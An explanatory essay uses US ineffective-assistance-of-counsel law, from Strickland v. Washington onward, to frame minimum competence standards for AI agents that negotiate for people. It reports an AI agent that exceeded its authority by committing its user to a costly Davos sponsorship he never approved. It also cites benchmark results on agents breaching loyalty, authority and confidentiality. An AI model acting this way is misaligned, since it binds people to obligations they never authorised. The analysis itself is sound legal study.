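# Minimum competence standards for AI agents, drawn from ineffective assistance law

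## What is an AI agent acting for someone, and why compare it with a defence lawyer?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person, such as making offers or accepting terms, rather than only giving advice. For example, a system that writes to a phone company, argues about a charge and accepts a credit is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to dispute the bill is not. The principal is the person the agent acts for. The provider is the company that builds the agent or offers it to the principal, and the counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of the deal.

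People increasingly let AI agents buy, book, bargain and complain for them, but there is no settled rule on how competent an agent has to be or who bears the loss when it does poor work. American courts have faced a similar question about criminal defence lawyers. Since 1984 they have used a two-part test to decide when a lawyer's work was so poor that the client's conviction or sentence must be set aside. Comparing AI agents with these lawyers is an analogy, since the test governs lawyers in criminal cases and has no legal force over software.

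### What a principal hands over

An AI agent chooses the steps towards a goal its user sets, whereas ordinary software carries out steps the user picks. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule the afternoon's meetings around a dentist appointment. The agent reads the calendars, writes to the other people and proposes new times. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, add the examples of comparing prices, negotiating, challenging unfair charges and managing subscriptions. They point out that this kind of help has so far gone mainly to people who could afford lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

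*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces a test of AI agents that negotiate for consumers. According to the paper, a person who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle gives the agent the authority to bind them, private information, and a stake in the outcome. The authority is the most likely of these to surprise people. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship that Heyneman had never seen, costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. No court ruled on whether he owed the full sum.

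That agent plainly did something its user had not asked for. A less obvious failure is harder to judge. In an invented example, a tenant moves out of a flat and asks an AI agent to recover a $1,200 deposit. The tenant sets no minimum and leaves the agent free to settle. The agent accepts the landlord's first offer of $400 without reading the lease, then accurately reports the settlement to the tenant. Nobody knows whether the landlord would have paid more. The lease might have entitled the landlord to keep $800 for repairs, or to keep nothing.

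### What agency law requires of a human agent

If the tenant had sent a friend, the law of agency would cover the arrangement. The standard summary of this judge-made law in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a scholarly work that courts treat as authoritative though it is not a statute. It defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests first.

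An agent's acts have legal consequences for the principal when the agent stays within the authority the principal gave, or when the counterparty reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has that authority. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes the agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality in dealings with outsiders. The rule is this strict for a commercial reason, which the computer scientist Mark Riedl and the law professor Deven Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025). If principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, counterparties could not rely on agents and would stop dealing with them. A landlord who settles in good faith with the tenant's authorised friend can therefore hold the tenant to $400, however carelessly the friend bargained, and the tenant's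 only recourse is against the friend.

That recourse depends on the duties an agent owes. The table lists the main duties with their section numbers in the Restatement, and shows how a representative in the deposit dispute might breach each one.

| Duty | What it requires | A breach in the deposit dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty (§ 8.01) | Acting for the principal's benefit | Settling low as a favour to a landlord who sends the agent other business |
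| Obedience (§ 8.09) | Staying within the authority given and following lawful instructions | Accepting $400 after the tenant said to take nothing below $900 |
| Confidentiality (§ 8.05) | Not using or passing on confidential information for anyone else's purposes | Selling the tenant's bank details to a letting agency |
| Candour (§ 8.11) | Telling the principal the facts the principal would want to know | Reporting that the landlord refused to go higher, when nobody had asked |
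| Care (§ 8.08) | Working as carefully and competently as agents in similar circumstances normally do | Accepting the first offer without reading the lease |

In the example, only the duty of care is in doubt. The agent had no conflicting interest, followed its instructions, leaked nothing and told the truth afterwards. Care is harder to check automatically than the other duties, which are well suited to rules that a computer can apply to a log. Liu's benchmark includes such rules for several of those duties. Under its loyalty rule, an agent is in breach if it settles below a limit the principal has set, and a simple program that always took the first offer did so in 99% of scenarios. The tenant in the example set no limit, so the $400 would not break this rule. To call the agent's work incompetent, someone has to say what competent work would have been.

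### Can software be an agent in law?

Scholars disagree about whether any of these duties apply to an AI system. The current Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, the AI agent's acceptance is the tenant's own, and the tenant is probably still left with a $400 settlement. Some writers would give sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, because they think the existing law of principals and agents would then protect both users and the people who deal with them.

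Desai and Riedl (2026) make the fullest recent case against that step in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They argue that agency rests on mutual consent, and software cannot consent to anything. Agency law also controls agents by threatening them with lost pay, damages and sometimes prosecution, and a program does not weigh penalties as a person does. They conclude that equating AI agents with human ones is "a mistake". Cheong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A human agent is one identifiable party, whereas what an AI agent does depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it and the user who typed the request. None of the companies fits the legal role of agent by itself, and the software has no assets or reputation to lose.

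These arguments are strong as statements of current doctrine, and they have practical consequences. DeMott notes that when the agent is human, a contract that sets up the essential structure of agency cannot disclaim the fiduciary duties that come with it. An AI agent usually reaches its user as a service under the provider's terms, and Desai and Riedl expect those terms to resemble ordinary software terms, which disclaim perfect operation. So the tenant may have less protection with the AI agent than with the friend. California does limit the provider's defences. Yao reports that a state statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence on its own. But the statute leaves open how to divide responsibility between user and developer, and it sets no level of competence.

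Agency law can still be useful for thinking about software, even if software does not have the legal status of an agent. Desai and Riedl themselves treat it as a specification that lists harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask how engineers could satisfy it. Kolt (2026) also uses agency law, along with the economics of delegation, to identify problems with AI agents, but warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. The law on defence lawyers can be used in the same limited way, as a source of well-developed questions.

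### Why the defence lawyer

A defence lawyer represents a person accused of a crime. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees the accused the effective assistance of a lawyer. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a claim of ineffective assistance succeeds only if the lawyer's performance was deficient and the deficiency prejudiced the defence. Although civil malpractice law, under which clients sue lawyers for money, is closer to a deposit dispute in some respects, the criminal cases are more useful here. Courts have applied one test in them to every sort of legal work for four decades, and have had to decide openly how much benefit of the doubt a lawyer's choices deserve.

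The comparison starts with the client, who usually cannot tell good work from bad. A convicted person sees the verdict but may never learn that the lawyer failed to telephone a witness. The tenant, likewise, sees $400 and a courteous message. Kolt counts this gap in information among the central problems of AI agents, and there is some evidence that it is real. Liu cites a pilot by the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents traded on employees' behalf. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice the difference. An agent can also reach an agreement without representing its client properly. Across the 17 openly available models that Liu tested, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Those tests used scripted counterparties and left out the strongest commercial models, so the figure may not hold for the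 best agents on sale.

Both kinds of work also allow many acceptable approaches. One lawyer may attack the prosecution's main witness while another concedes the facts and argues about intent, and either approach may be sound. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for one courier when others charge $100 and $75. They think the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive courier, given the urgency and the lack of instructions. The deposit agent also had a range of choices. It could have sent photographs of the clean flat, asked for an itemised list of repairs, proposed $900 or threatened a claim in court. A quick settlement might have suited a tenant who needed the money that week. A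 minimum standard that prescribed one script would fail a good deal of competent work. The narrower criticism of the deposit agent is that it chose without looking at the document that set out what the tenant was owed.

Results are also an unreliable guide to the quality of the work. Some defendants have excellent lawyers and are convicted because the evidence is overwhelming, and some tenants lose their deposit because they did ruin the carpet. Liu built this possibility into the benchmark. In a tenth of the scenarios, no agreement within the principal's limits exists, and the agent should walk away with nothing. Anyone who looked only at the money recovered would mark that agent down for doing its job. A careless agent, meanwhile, may get a good result because the landlord is generous. If the lease allowed only $400, the agent was still careless not to read it, but the tenant lost nothing.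 Under the test for lawyers, whether the work was poor and whether poor work changed the result are separate questions.

Often nobody can answer one of these questions. The burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact, then decides who loses. Suppose the tenant seeks compensation from the provider, and the landlord will not say what a firmer negotiator would have got. On the same evidence, the tenant loses if they have to prove that competent work would have recovered more, and the provider loses if it has to prove that it would not have. In criminal cases the burden falls on the client, who must prove both the deficient performance and the prejudice, as Sabet (2024) states in *A Broken Shield*, an article on defendants whose lawyers were racist.

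A defence lawyer is a licensed human who defends one client against the state's power to imprison, while an AI agent is a commercial product that a great many people may use at once, mostly in disputes about money with private parties.

As of December 2026 no author appears to have applied the *Strickland* test itself to AI agents, though the literature is growing so fast that an exception may well exist. *Private Again* (2026), which is about AI agents that shield their users from discrimination, invokes *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 decision that gave poor defendants a lawyer at public expense. It argues that access to protective agents should not depend on ability to pay, but does not extend the parallel to how good those agents must be. Yao comes closer by proposing a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, built on checks that the agent respects its constraints, openness about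 what it does not know, confirmation as it goes, and logs fit for later investigation. Yao draws the standard from accident law and the philosophy of planning, and its central question is where an interaction departed from what the user had authorised, which never happened in the deposit case.

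## How does the law decide that a lawyer was ineffective?

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a client complained that his lawyer had barely looked for evidence that might have spared him a death sentence, though the lawyer had done nothing he had forbidden. The complaint resembles the one against the deposit agent, which followed its instructions but never read the lease. The Court used the case to define both parts of its test. Deficient performance is work below an objective standard of reasonableness, and prejudice is a reasonable probability that competent work would have changed the result.

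### What David Washington's lawyer did

Over ten days in September 1976, David Washington committed a series of crimes in Florida, including three murders by stabbing. After his two accomplices were arrested, he surrendered and confessed to some of his crimes. The state appointed an experienced criminal lawyer, who at first worked actively on the case. Then the lawyer learned that Washington had, against his advice, confessed to the other two murders, and he came to feel the case was hopeless. Washington rejected his advice three more times. He gave up his right to a jury trial, pleaded guilty to all charges and turned down an advisory jury at sentencing, which left a judge alone to decide whether he would be sentenced to death.

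When Washington pleaded guilty, he told the judge that he had committed a string of burglaries but had no significant criminal record before the burglaries, and that he had been under extreme stress because he could not support his family. The judge said he had great respect for people who admit responsibility, and the lawyer built the sentencing case largely on that remark. The lawyer talked to Washington about his background and telephoned his wife and mother, but after one failed attempt to meet them he did not try again. He did not look for other character witnesses or ask for a psychiatric examination. He reasoned that the judge had already heard about the stress from Washington, and that if the defence offered nothing new, the prosecution could not cross-examine Washington about it or call its own psychiatrist. The lawyer also persuaded the judge to exclude Washington's criminal record,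 and he did not ask for a background report because it would have included the record.

The judge found several aggravating circumstances, which count in favour of a death sentence, and at most one minor circumstance against it. He sentenced Washington to death for each murder. Washington later challenged the sentence with statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him, and two expert reports describing him as "chronically frustrated and depressed" over money. His new lawyer, Richard Shapiro, told the justices that a proper investigation would also have uncovered abuse and neglect in Washington's childhood, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *This Day In Supreme Court History*.

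The Florida courts rejected the claim. A federal trial court thought that the lawyer had made errors of judgement but that they had not affected the sentence. A federal appeals court then wrote its own detailed rules on how much a lawyer must investigate and sent the case back to be reconsidered. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and let the sentence stand, and Florida executed Washington two months later.

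### Was the work reasonable?

For the first part of the test, the Supreme Court judges a lawyer by "reasonableness under prevailing professional norms". The Court said a lawyer's basic duties include being loyal, avoiding conflicts of interest, arguing the client's cause, consulting the client on important decisions, reporting important developments, and bringing enough skill and knowledge to make the trial a real contest. But it refused to turn these duties into a checklist, and it treated the American Bar Association's published standards only as guides. It reasoned that cases differ too much for detailed rules, which would also restrict a lawyer's freedom over tactics and distract from vigorous advocacy. The minimum is deliberately lower than good practice because the constitutional guarantee, the Court added, exists to make trials fair and not to improve the quality of lawyers' work in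 general.

A court applying the test must start from a strong presumption that the lawyer acted competently. The client has to identify particular acts or omissions and show that they fell outside the wide range of competent work. The court judges them as they looked at the time, on the facts the lawyer then had. This deference is partly meant to make the judgment more accurate, because almost any choice can look like a mistake once a defence has failed, and even the best lawyers would not defend the same client in the same way. The justices also expected that close scrutiny would cause many convictions to be followed by a second trial, this time of the lawyer, and would make lawyers more timid, less willing to take appointed cases and less able to keep their clients' trust.

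Courts give a lawyer's choice more protection the more thoroughly the lawyer investigated before making it. The Supreme Court has called strategic choices made after a thorough investigation of the law and the facts "virtually unchallengeable". A choice made after a partial investigation is reasonable only to the extent that sound professional judgement supports limiting the investigation. The lawyer must either investigate or have a good reason not to, and courts defer heavily to the lawyer on whether the reason was good. For example, the client may have already explained the relevant facts, or given the lawyer reason to think that a line of inquiry would be useless or harmful. If the same test applied to AI agents, the deposit agent's $400 settlement would be hard to attack if the agent had read the lease and decided that a quick deal was best. It did not read the lease, so the question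 is whether it had a good reason not to, such as the tenant having already described the terms.

The majority thought Washington's lawyer had good reasons for leaving out character and psychological evidence. He knew that the judge valued people who owned up to their crimes, the aggravating circumstances were overwhelming, and he had gathered from talking to Washington that such evidence would help little. Leaving it out also kept out Washington's criminal record. The majority considered the decision reasonable even without the presumption in the lawyer's favour.

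### Would competent work have changed the result?

The Supreme Court considered several ways to define prejudice. Requiring only some conceivable effect on the outcome would have been too weak, because nearly everything a lawyer does would meet that test. Shapiro proposed asking whether the errors had impaired the presentation of the defence. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law, Chief Justice Warren Burger worried at the hearing that this would wipe out at least half of the criminal cases that come to trial. The written opinion rejected the proposal for a different reason. Every real error impairs the defence to some degree, so that test gives a court no way to pick out the serious ones.

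The strictest option was to make the client show that the errors more likely than not changed the outcome. The Supreme Court saw advantages in this rule, which judges were used to and which respected the need for criminal cases to end. But courts used it for requests for a new trial based on new evidence, where they assumed that the first trial had everything a fair trial needs. A client who claims that their lawyer was incompetent is saying that one of those essentials was missing, so there is less reason to protect the verdict. The Court therefore chose to require a "reasonable probability" of a different result, which it defined as a probability large enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. It adapted this test from cases in which prosecutors had withheld evidence favourable to the defence or the government had deported a possible witness.

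The justices put no number on "reasonable probability". Suppose, in the deposit example, that a competent negotiator would have had a 30% chance of getting more than $400. The tenant would lose under a more-likely-than-not rule but might win under *Strickland*, if 30% is enough to shake confidence in the settlement. The justices expected the difference between the two rules to matter only in "the rarest case".

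To estimate the probability, a court looks at all the evidence and asks which findings the errors could have affected. A weakly supported verdict is easier to overturn than one with overwhelming support. The court must also assume a reasonable and conscientious decision-maker, and ignore the actual judge's reputation for harshness or leniency. Washington's lawyer could therefore consider that reputation when he chose a strategy, even though nobody could use it afterwards to argue about prejudice. The Supreme Court found Washington's claim even weaker on prejudice. The new witnesses would have said that he was generally a good person, which would have changed little, and using their testimony might have let in his criminal record. The expert reports contradicted the argument that he had been suffering from extreme disturbance.

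The majority left the burden of proof with the client because the government does not make the defence lawyer's errors and cannot prevent them. It added that these errors vary endlessly and are as likely to be harmless as harmful, so courts cannot sort them in advance by the damage they usually do.

Judges may take the two parts of the test in either order and may stop as soon as one fails. The Supreme Court wrote, "The object of an ineffectiveness claim is not to grade counsel's performance," and told judges to decide on lack of prejudice alone whenever that was easier, which it expected would often be the case. This saves effort and spares lawyers some scrutiny. But a court can then reject a claim without ruling on whether the lawyer's conduct was acceptable, which gives other lawyers no guidance on the minimum standard.

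### Marshall's dissent and the answers to it

Justice Thurgood Marshall was the only member of the Supreme Court to reject the test itself. He wrote that telling lawyers to behave reasonably tells them "almost nothing". He expected judges to fall back on their own intuitions, and the standard either to have no effect or to vary too much from court to court. He asked whether the reasonably competent lawyer was one whom a client had paid enough to prepare thoroughly, or an appointed one with little time and money. He also asked whether the standard should vary by region if the quality of lawyers does. The majority did not answer these questions about the comparator, the person whose work a court compares with the lawyer's.

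Marshall agreed that tactics need latitude, but he thought uniform rules could cover much of the rest of a defence lawyer's job, such as preparing for trial, applying for bail, conferring with the client, making timely objections and filing a notice of appeal. The majority replied that no set of rules could allow for the variety of cases. Justice William Brennan joined the majority's opinion but would have set aside Washington's sentence because he considered every death sentence unconstitutional. He was more hopeful about the standard, which he thought was precise enough to identify serious failures, and he thought lower courts could develop more detailed principles case by case. Judge-made law normally grows this way, but that depends on courts deciding whether lawyers performed adequately, so allowing them to skip the question hinders its growth.

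Marshall was also troubled by the "strong" presumption that a lawyer was competent. He had no objection if it meant only that the client had the burden of proof. If it meant more, he thought it would protect convictions that incompetent work had helped to produce, because the range of reasonable conduct already gave lawyers enough room. He worried less than the majority about a flood of claims, since he trusted judges to dismiss the bad ones quickly.

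Marshall's main argument against the prejudice requirement was that a lawyer's incompetence can leave no evidence that it harmed the client. A good lawyer can sometimes defeat a case that looks unbeatable. A judge who reads the record afterwards cannot tell how the prosecution's witnesses would have held up under skilled questioning, and the record may lack facts that would have helped the client because the lawyer never looked for them. Marshall therefore called it "senseless" to make the client prove harm. He would have ordered a new trial whenever a lawyer's work fell below the constitutional standard.

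The majority never answered this argument directly. Its lower threshold helps a client whose evidence puts the chance of a different result below 50%, but does little for a client who has no evidence. Brennan answered that the prejudice requirement was no "insurmountable obstacle", and that a client would not need to prove prejudice if the incompetence was bad enough to leave him with no real lawyer. Washington's later lawyers did find the witnesses, so his case is not the clearest example of Marshall's point. Proving prejudice is harder when a witness has died, or when nobody can say what the missed inquiry would have turned up. The deposit example is of the second kind, because no record shows how the landlord would have answered a firmer demand.

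Marshall and the majority also disagreed about the purpose of the right to counsel, and no fact about trials can settle that disagreement. The majority thought a lawyer's help matters because it makes the result reliable, so a plainly guilty defendant with a poor lawyer has lost nothing the Constitution protects. Marshall thought even this defendant was entitled to a fair procedure with an able advocate.

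On the facts, Marshall thought the majority had treated the lawyer's failure to look for character evidence as a strategy. Leaving that evidence out might have been justified if the lawyer had first found out what there was. Several people would have described Washington as a responsible, non-violent man who was devoted to his family and active in his church. Since judges and juries had shown mercy after crimes at least as terrible, Marshall saw a significant chance that Washington would have received a life sentence if they had testified. He argued that in death penalty cases such a chance should be enough to win a new hearing.

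### When courts presume prejudice

Even the majority accepted that some failures should count as harmful without proof of their effect. It set out the main kinds in *United States v. Cronic* (1984), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on the same day. Courts presume prejudice when the accused has no lawyer at a critical stage, or has one who entirely fails to test the prosecution's case. They also presume it when the circumstances are so bad that hardly any lawyer could have helped. The Court's example was *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), in which young, illiterate defendants faced the death penalty. The trial judge had at first appointed every member of the local bar to represent them, and nobody took clear responsibility for the defence until the morning of the trial.

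Courts presume prejudice in these situations because harm is so likely that it is not worth litigating case by case. In *Strickland* the Supreme Court added that such failures are easy to identify, and easy for the government to prevent because the prosecution is directly responsible for them. That last reason is weaker, since the Court had explained in a footnote in *Cronic* that a trial's fairness does not depend on whether the cause of the failure lies outside the lawyer. Marshall cited that footnote when he argued that a client should not have to prove prejudice just because the lawyer, and not the state, was to blame.

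Harrison Cronic's case shows how narrow the presumption is. He was charged with a fraud that moved more than $9.4 million in cheques between two banks. The government had investigated for four and a half years, while his lawyer, a young property specialist who had never tried a case before a jury, had 25 days to prepare. Cronic was sentenced to 25 years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the conviction solely because of the circumstances of his defence. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It observed that every experienced trial lawyer once had a first case, and that a background in property deals might help in a case about financial transactions. Most of the bank records were beyond dispute, so the lawyer mainly had to argue about intent. Cronic could still win, but he had to point to specific errors in his lawyer's work, because inexperience alone was not enough.

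A lawyer who is physically present can still count as absent. Brennan quoted a lower court's view that a sleeping lawyer is the same as no lawyer. *Dreaming of Effective Assistance*, later published in *Temple Law Review*, examines three federal appeals over lawyers who slept during trial and uses them to develop a test for when a lawyer has so completely stopped functioning as counsel that courts should presume prejudice.

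Courts apply a more limited presumption to conflicts of interest, under *Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980). When a lawyer serves two clients whose interests clash, the harm often comes from what the lawyer refrains from doing, which the trial record will not show. In *Strickland*, the Supreme Court gave this difficulty of measuring the harm as one reason for the rule. It also reasoned that loyalty is perhaps a lawyer's most basic duty, and that trial judges can often spot a likely conflict early and ask about it. The client must still prove that the lawyer actively represented conflicting interests and that the conflict made the lawyer's performance worse, but need not prove that it affected the verdict.

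The presumption also applies in some cases where the lawyer never filed an appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Roe v. Flores-Ortega* (2000) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to murder in California and had 60 days to appeal. His lawyer wrote "bring appeal papers" in her file but filed nothing, and he was apparently locked up and unable to reach her until after the deadline. He said she had promised to file, but the court that heard the evidence could not establish whether she had made that promise.

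The justices held that a lawyer who ignores a client's instruction to appeal acts unreasonably and cannot defend the omission as strategy, because filing the notice, usually a single sentence, takes no judgement. If the client gave no clear instruction, the lawyer must discuss an appeal whenever a rational client would want one or this client has shown interest in one. Justice David Souter and two colleagues would have required that discussion in almost every case, because leaving a client without advice is not a tactic. The majority expected courts to find a duty to discuss an appeal in the vast majority of cases but again declined to make it a fixed rule.

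The Supreme Court reasoned that courts normally make a client prove harm because they presume that a completed proceeding was reliable, but they cannot presume this about an appeal that never took place. To establish prejudice, the client must show a reasonable probability that he would have appealed if the lawyer had done the job properly, but need not show that the appeal had any merit. The justices thought it would be unfair to demand proof of merit from a poor person, perhaps without a lawyer, before any advocate had searched the record for grounds. Marshall had made a similar point about evidence that is missing because a lawyer did not do the work, and the majority accepted it here for the loss of a whole proceeding.

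The U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule in *Garza v. Idaho* (2019). Gilberto Garza had signed plea agreements in which he gave up his right to appeal, then repeatedly asked his lawyer to appeal anyway. The lawyer told him an appeal was problematic and did not file. The Court presumed prejudice by six votes to three, reasoning that no such waiver rules out every possible claim and that the decision to appeal belongs to the client. The remedy gave Garza only the chance to appeal that he should have had. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Garza had bargained for a ten-year sentence, had avoided a possible life sentence and now wanted to challenge the term he had agreed to. He wrote that the majority had created a "defendant-always-wins" rule and that the lawyer had acted reasonably, because an appeal could have put the bargain at risk.

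### When the lawyer overrides the client's goal

The U.S. Supreme Court did not apply the *Strickland* test in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy was accused of killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police had committed the murders. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and believed that admitting the killings was the only way to avoid a death sentence. McCoy was furious and told him not to. English still told the jury that his client had committed three murders, then argued that McCoy's mental state made the crime less than first-degree murder. The jury convicted McCoy of first-degree murder on all three counts and returned three death verdicts.

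The majority accepted that English's judgement about the odds was reasonable, but it ordered a new trial because the client decides the objective of the defence and the lawyer only decides how to pursue it. Some defendants want above all to avoid admitting that they killed their relatives, and some would rather risk execution for a tiny chance of acquittal than spend their lives in prison. Since the case concerned the client's autonomy and not the lawyer's competence, McCoy did not have to prove prejudice. The majority classed the violation as a structural error. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Defendant’s Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence* explains that such errors affect the framework of the trial, so courts presume harm and reverse automatically. The majority also thought the effect of a lawyer's admission of the client's guilt was impossible to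 measure, because it would almost certainly sway a jury.

The client has to object, however. In an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, the lawyer also conceded guilt, but the client barely responded when the lawyer explained the plan, and he complained only after the trial. He had set no objective for the lawyer to override, and the Supreme Court's later ruling left *Nixon* undisturbed.

Justice Samuel Alito and two other justices dissented in *McCoy*. Alito pointed out that English had never conceded first-degree murder, only that McCoy did the killing, which is one element of that crime. McCoy's new lawyer had suggested that English could have kept silent about who fired the shots and disputed only the intent. If so, Alito argued, the whole constitutional violation consisted of one clause in English's speech to the jury. He also thought the case was highly unusual and unlikely to recur, though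 the majority could point to three state supreme courts that had faced the same conflict in the previous twenty years.

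## What happens to ineffectiveness claims in practice?

Very few ineffectiveness claims succeed in either state or federal court. Defendants usually make the claim after the trial and first appeal, in a new proceeding in the courts of the state that convicted them. If those courts reject it, they can file a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a federal court to decide whether their imprisonment is lawful. Claims fail for various reasons, and success rates are a poor measure of how well defence lawyers work.

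### How many claims succeed?

King (2013), in *Enforcing Effective Assistance After Martinez*, reports the outcomes of a random sample of more than 2,300 habeas cases, excluding death penalty cases, that state prisoners filed in federal courts in 2003 and 2004. About half of the prisoners alleged some kind of ineffective assistance. Two of them, fewer than one in 500, won because of their trial lawyers' failures.

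King also estimated a success rate for Michigan, whose attorney general's office defended 3,605 federal petitions between 2005 and 2010. Federal trial courts granted 45 of them because of a trial lawyer's failures, but appeals courts reversed at least 17 of those decisions, leaving at most 28. Nobody had counted how many prisoners had made such a claim, so King assumed that courts had dismissed about 1,800 more petitions without asking the state to respond, and that 39% of the total of about 5,400 had blamed a trial lawyer. On those assumptions, about 2,100 petitions made the claim and 1.3% of them succeeded. If only half as many had made it, the rate would still be under 3%.

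Data on state courts is patchier because no national body was collecting it. King obtained results from a few states, and the table shows the results that cover claims of every kind, not just complaints about lawyers.

| State | Cases | Share that won any relief |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Petitions outside death penalty cases | About 4% |
| Washington | 3,801 petitions that the appeals court closed in 2008–2011 | 1.2% (the court sent some others to trial courts, with unknown results) |
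| South Carolina | 1,727 cases decided in 2010–2011 | At most 2.4% |
| Colorado | 79 motions in four districts, filed between November 2011 and April 2012 | 2 motions, with 11 still undecided |
| Pennsylvania | 1,377 cases filed in 2011 and closed by February 2013 | About 18% |

In Pennsylvania, 44% of successful prisoners only got back a lost chance to appeal or to file a motion after sentencing, so the state is less of an exception than it looks. Fewer than 2% of all Pennsylvania cases clearly ended in a new trial or a withdrawn guilty plea. King also cites an older study of four states, which found that 8% of ineffectiveness claims succeeded in the early 1990s.

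These figures are all more than a decade old. Egnor's *In the Sixth Round, You Go Down (On Your Sword)* (2025) describes a dramatic increase in both claims and overturned convictions, and argues that some lawyers may do poor work on purpose to give their clients grounds for a later challenge. Even with more convictions overturned, the success rate could still be tiny if the number of claims is large enough.

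### Why do so few succeed?

Many of the claims are probably weak. A convicted person has a reason to blame the lawyer whether or not the lawyer made a mistake, and judges often find that the trial record contradicts the complaint. But prosecutors collected some of that evidence specifically to defeat such claims. King describes prosecutors who ask every defendant to sign a statement saying they are satisfied with their lawyer's work. A client who cannot tell good work from bad may sign it sincerely even if the lawyer did a poor job. Other prosecutors, in Tennessee, make no plea offer unless the defence lawyer signs a form confirming that the client received it. One of them told King that defence lawyers "love it because it protects them from ineffectiveness claims".

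Most prisoners also argue their claims alone. In the federal cases, 7% had a lawyer and fewer than 1% got a hearing at which they could present evidence. Of the twelve who won at the first federal stage, eight had lawyers, though the lawyers may have taken the strongest cases. But the shortage of lawyers cannot fully explain the low success rate, because these claims also rarely succeed in Michigan's state courts. Prisoners there raise them on their first appeal, when they all have a lawyer, and the appeals court can order a hearing if it needs more facts. In Wayne County, which handles about a quarter of the state's criminal cases, courts granted relief for ineffective assistance in five of more than 1,200 appeals between 2008 and 2011. If defendants there made the claim as often as others in Michigan, about 1% of the claims succeeded.

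Courts reject many other petitions without asking whether the lawyer did poor work. In the federal study, they dismissed 29% because the prisoner had filed too late or had already filed once, and 13% at least partly because the prisoner had broken a state procedural rule. In *Martinez v. Ryan* (2012), the Supreme Court made a narrow exception for prisoners who had failed to raise an ineffectiveness claim in state court because they had no lawyer there, or an ineffective one. Ten years later, in *Shinn v. Ramirez*, the Court took back much of that help by restricting federal hearings to gather new evidence for such claims. A prisoner can now lose because a second lawyer failed to document what the first one did wrong. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, complained that Arizona, where the case arose, had not raised the pay of court-appointed lawyers in some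 30 years (Totenberg, 2022, *Supreme Court hobbles challenges by inmates based on poor legal representation*).

Most convicted people never file. In King's data, the number of petitions in state courts was roughly 3% of the number of convictions. Many prisoners finish their sentences before they can file. People who pleaded guilty have a reason not to file, since a win would cancel the plea bargain and revive the original charges.

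Many filters stand between a lawyer's mistake and a successful claim, so the success rate cannot show how common mistakes are. Likewise, a provider could not prove that its AI agent was competent by showing that hardly any users had won complaints about it. King concludes that states need a way to secure competent lawyers other than case-by-case review.

### What happened to people who were innocent?

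*Court Findings of Ineffective Assistance of Counsel Claims in Post-Conviction Appeals* (West, 2010) examines claims by people known to have been wrongly convicted. West, then research director of the Innocence Project, searched for published appeals by the first 255 people exonerated by DNA testing. She found 54 who had claimed ineffective assistance and received a ruling on it. Courts rejected 44 of the claims, upheld seven, and in the other three either decided that the lawyer's poor work had done no harm or sent the case back for further review. The count excludes unpublished decisions.

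A careful lawyer can lose to an honest but mistaken eyewitness, so a client's innocence does not show that the lawyer performed badly, and some of the 44 rejections may have been correct. West's conclusion that exonerees seem no more likely to win than other prisoners is also weakly supported. Their success rate was 13%, against 8% in the four-state study from the early 1990s, but the first figure comes from published appeals and the second from cases filed in state courts, and seven wins are too few to establish whether exonerees do better.

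The exonerees' cases still matter because they test the common assumption that claims fail on prejudice because the prisoner was plainly guilty. Earl Washington's lawyer in Virginia did not present laboratory results on semen stains that pointed away from Washington. According to West, the court thought the other evidence was strong enough for the jury to have convicted him anyway. That evidence was essentially a confession investigators obtained by interrogating him almost a year after the crime. DNA testing later cleared him. A judge decides prejudice by weighing the missing evidence against what the jury heard, so false but convincing evidence will make the lawyer's failure look harmless.

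West also noticed that courts tended to give a lawyer the benefit of the doubt when nothing in the record explained the lawyer's choice. She gives no count, but the presumption of competence would lead one to expect this. If a similar presumption covered AI agents, the agent that settled the deposit dispute for $400 would be safer with no record of its reasons than with a log showing that it never considered reading the lease.

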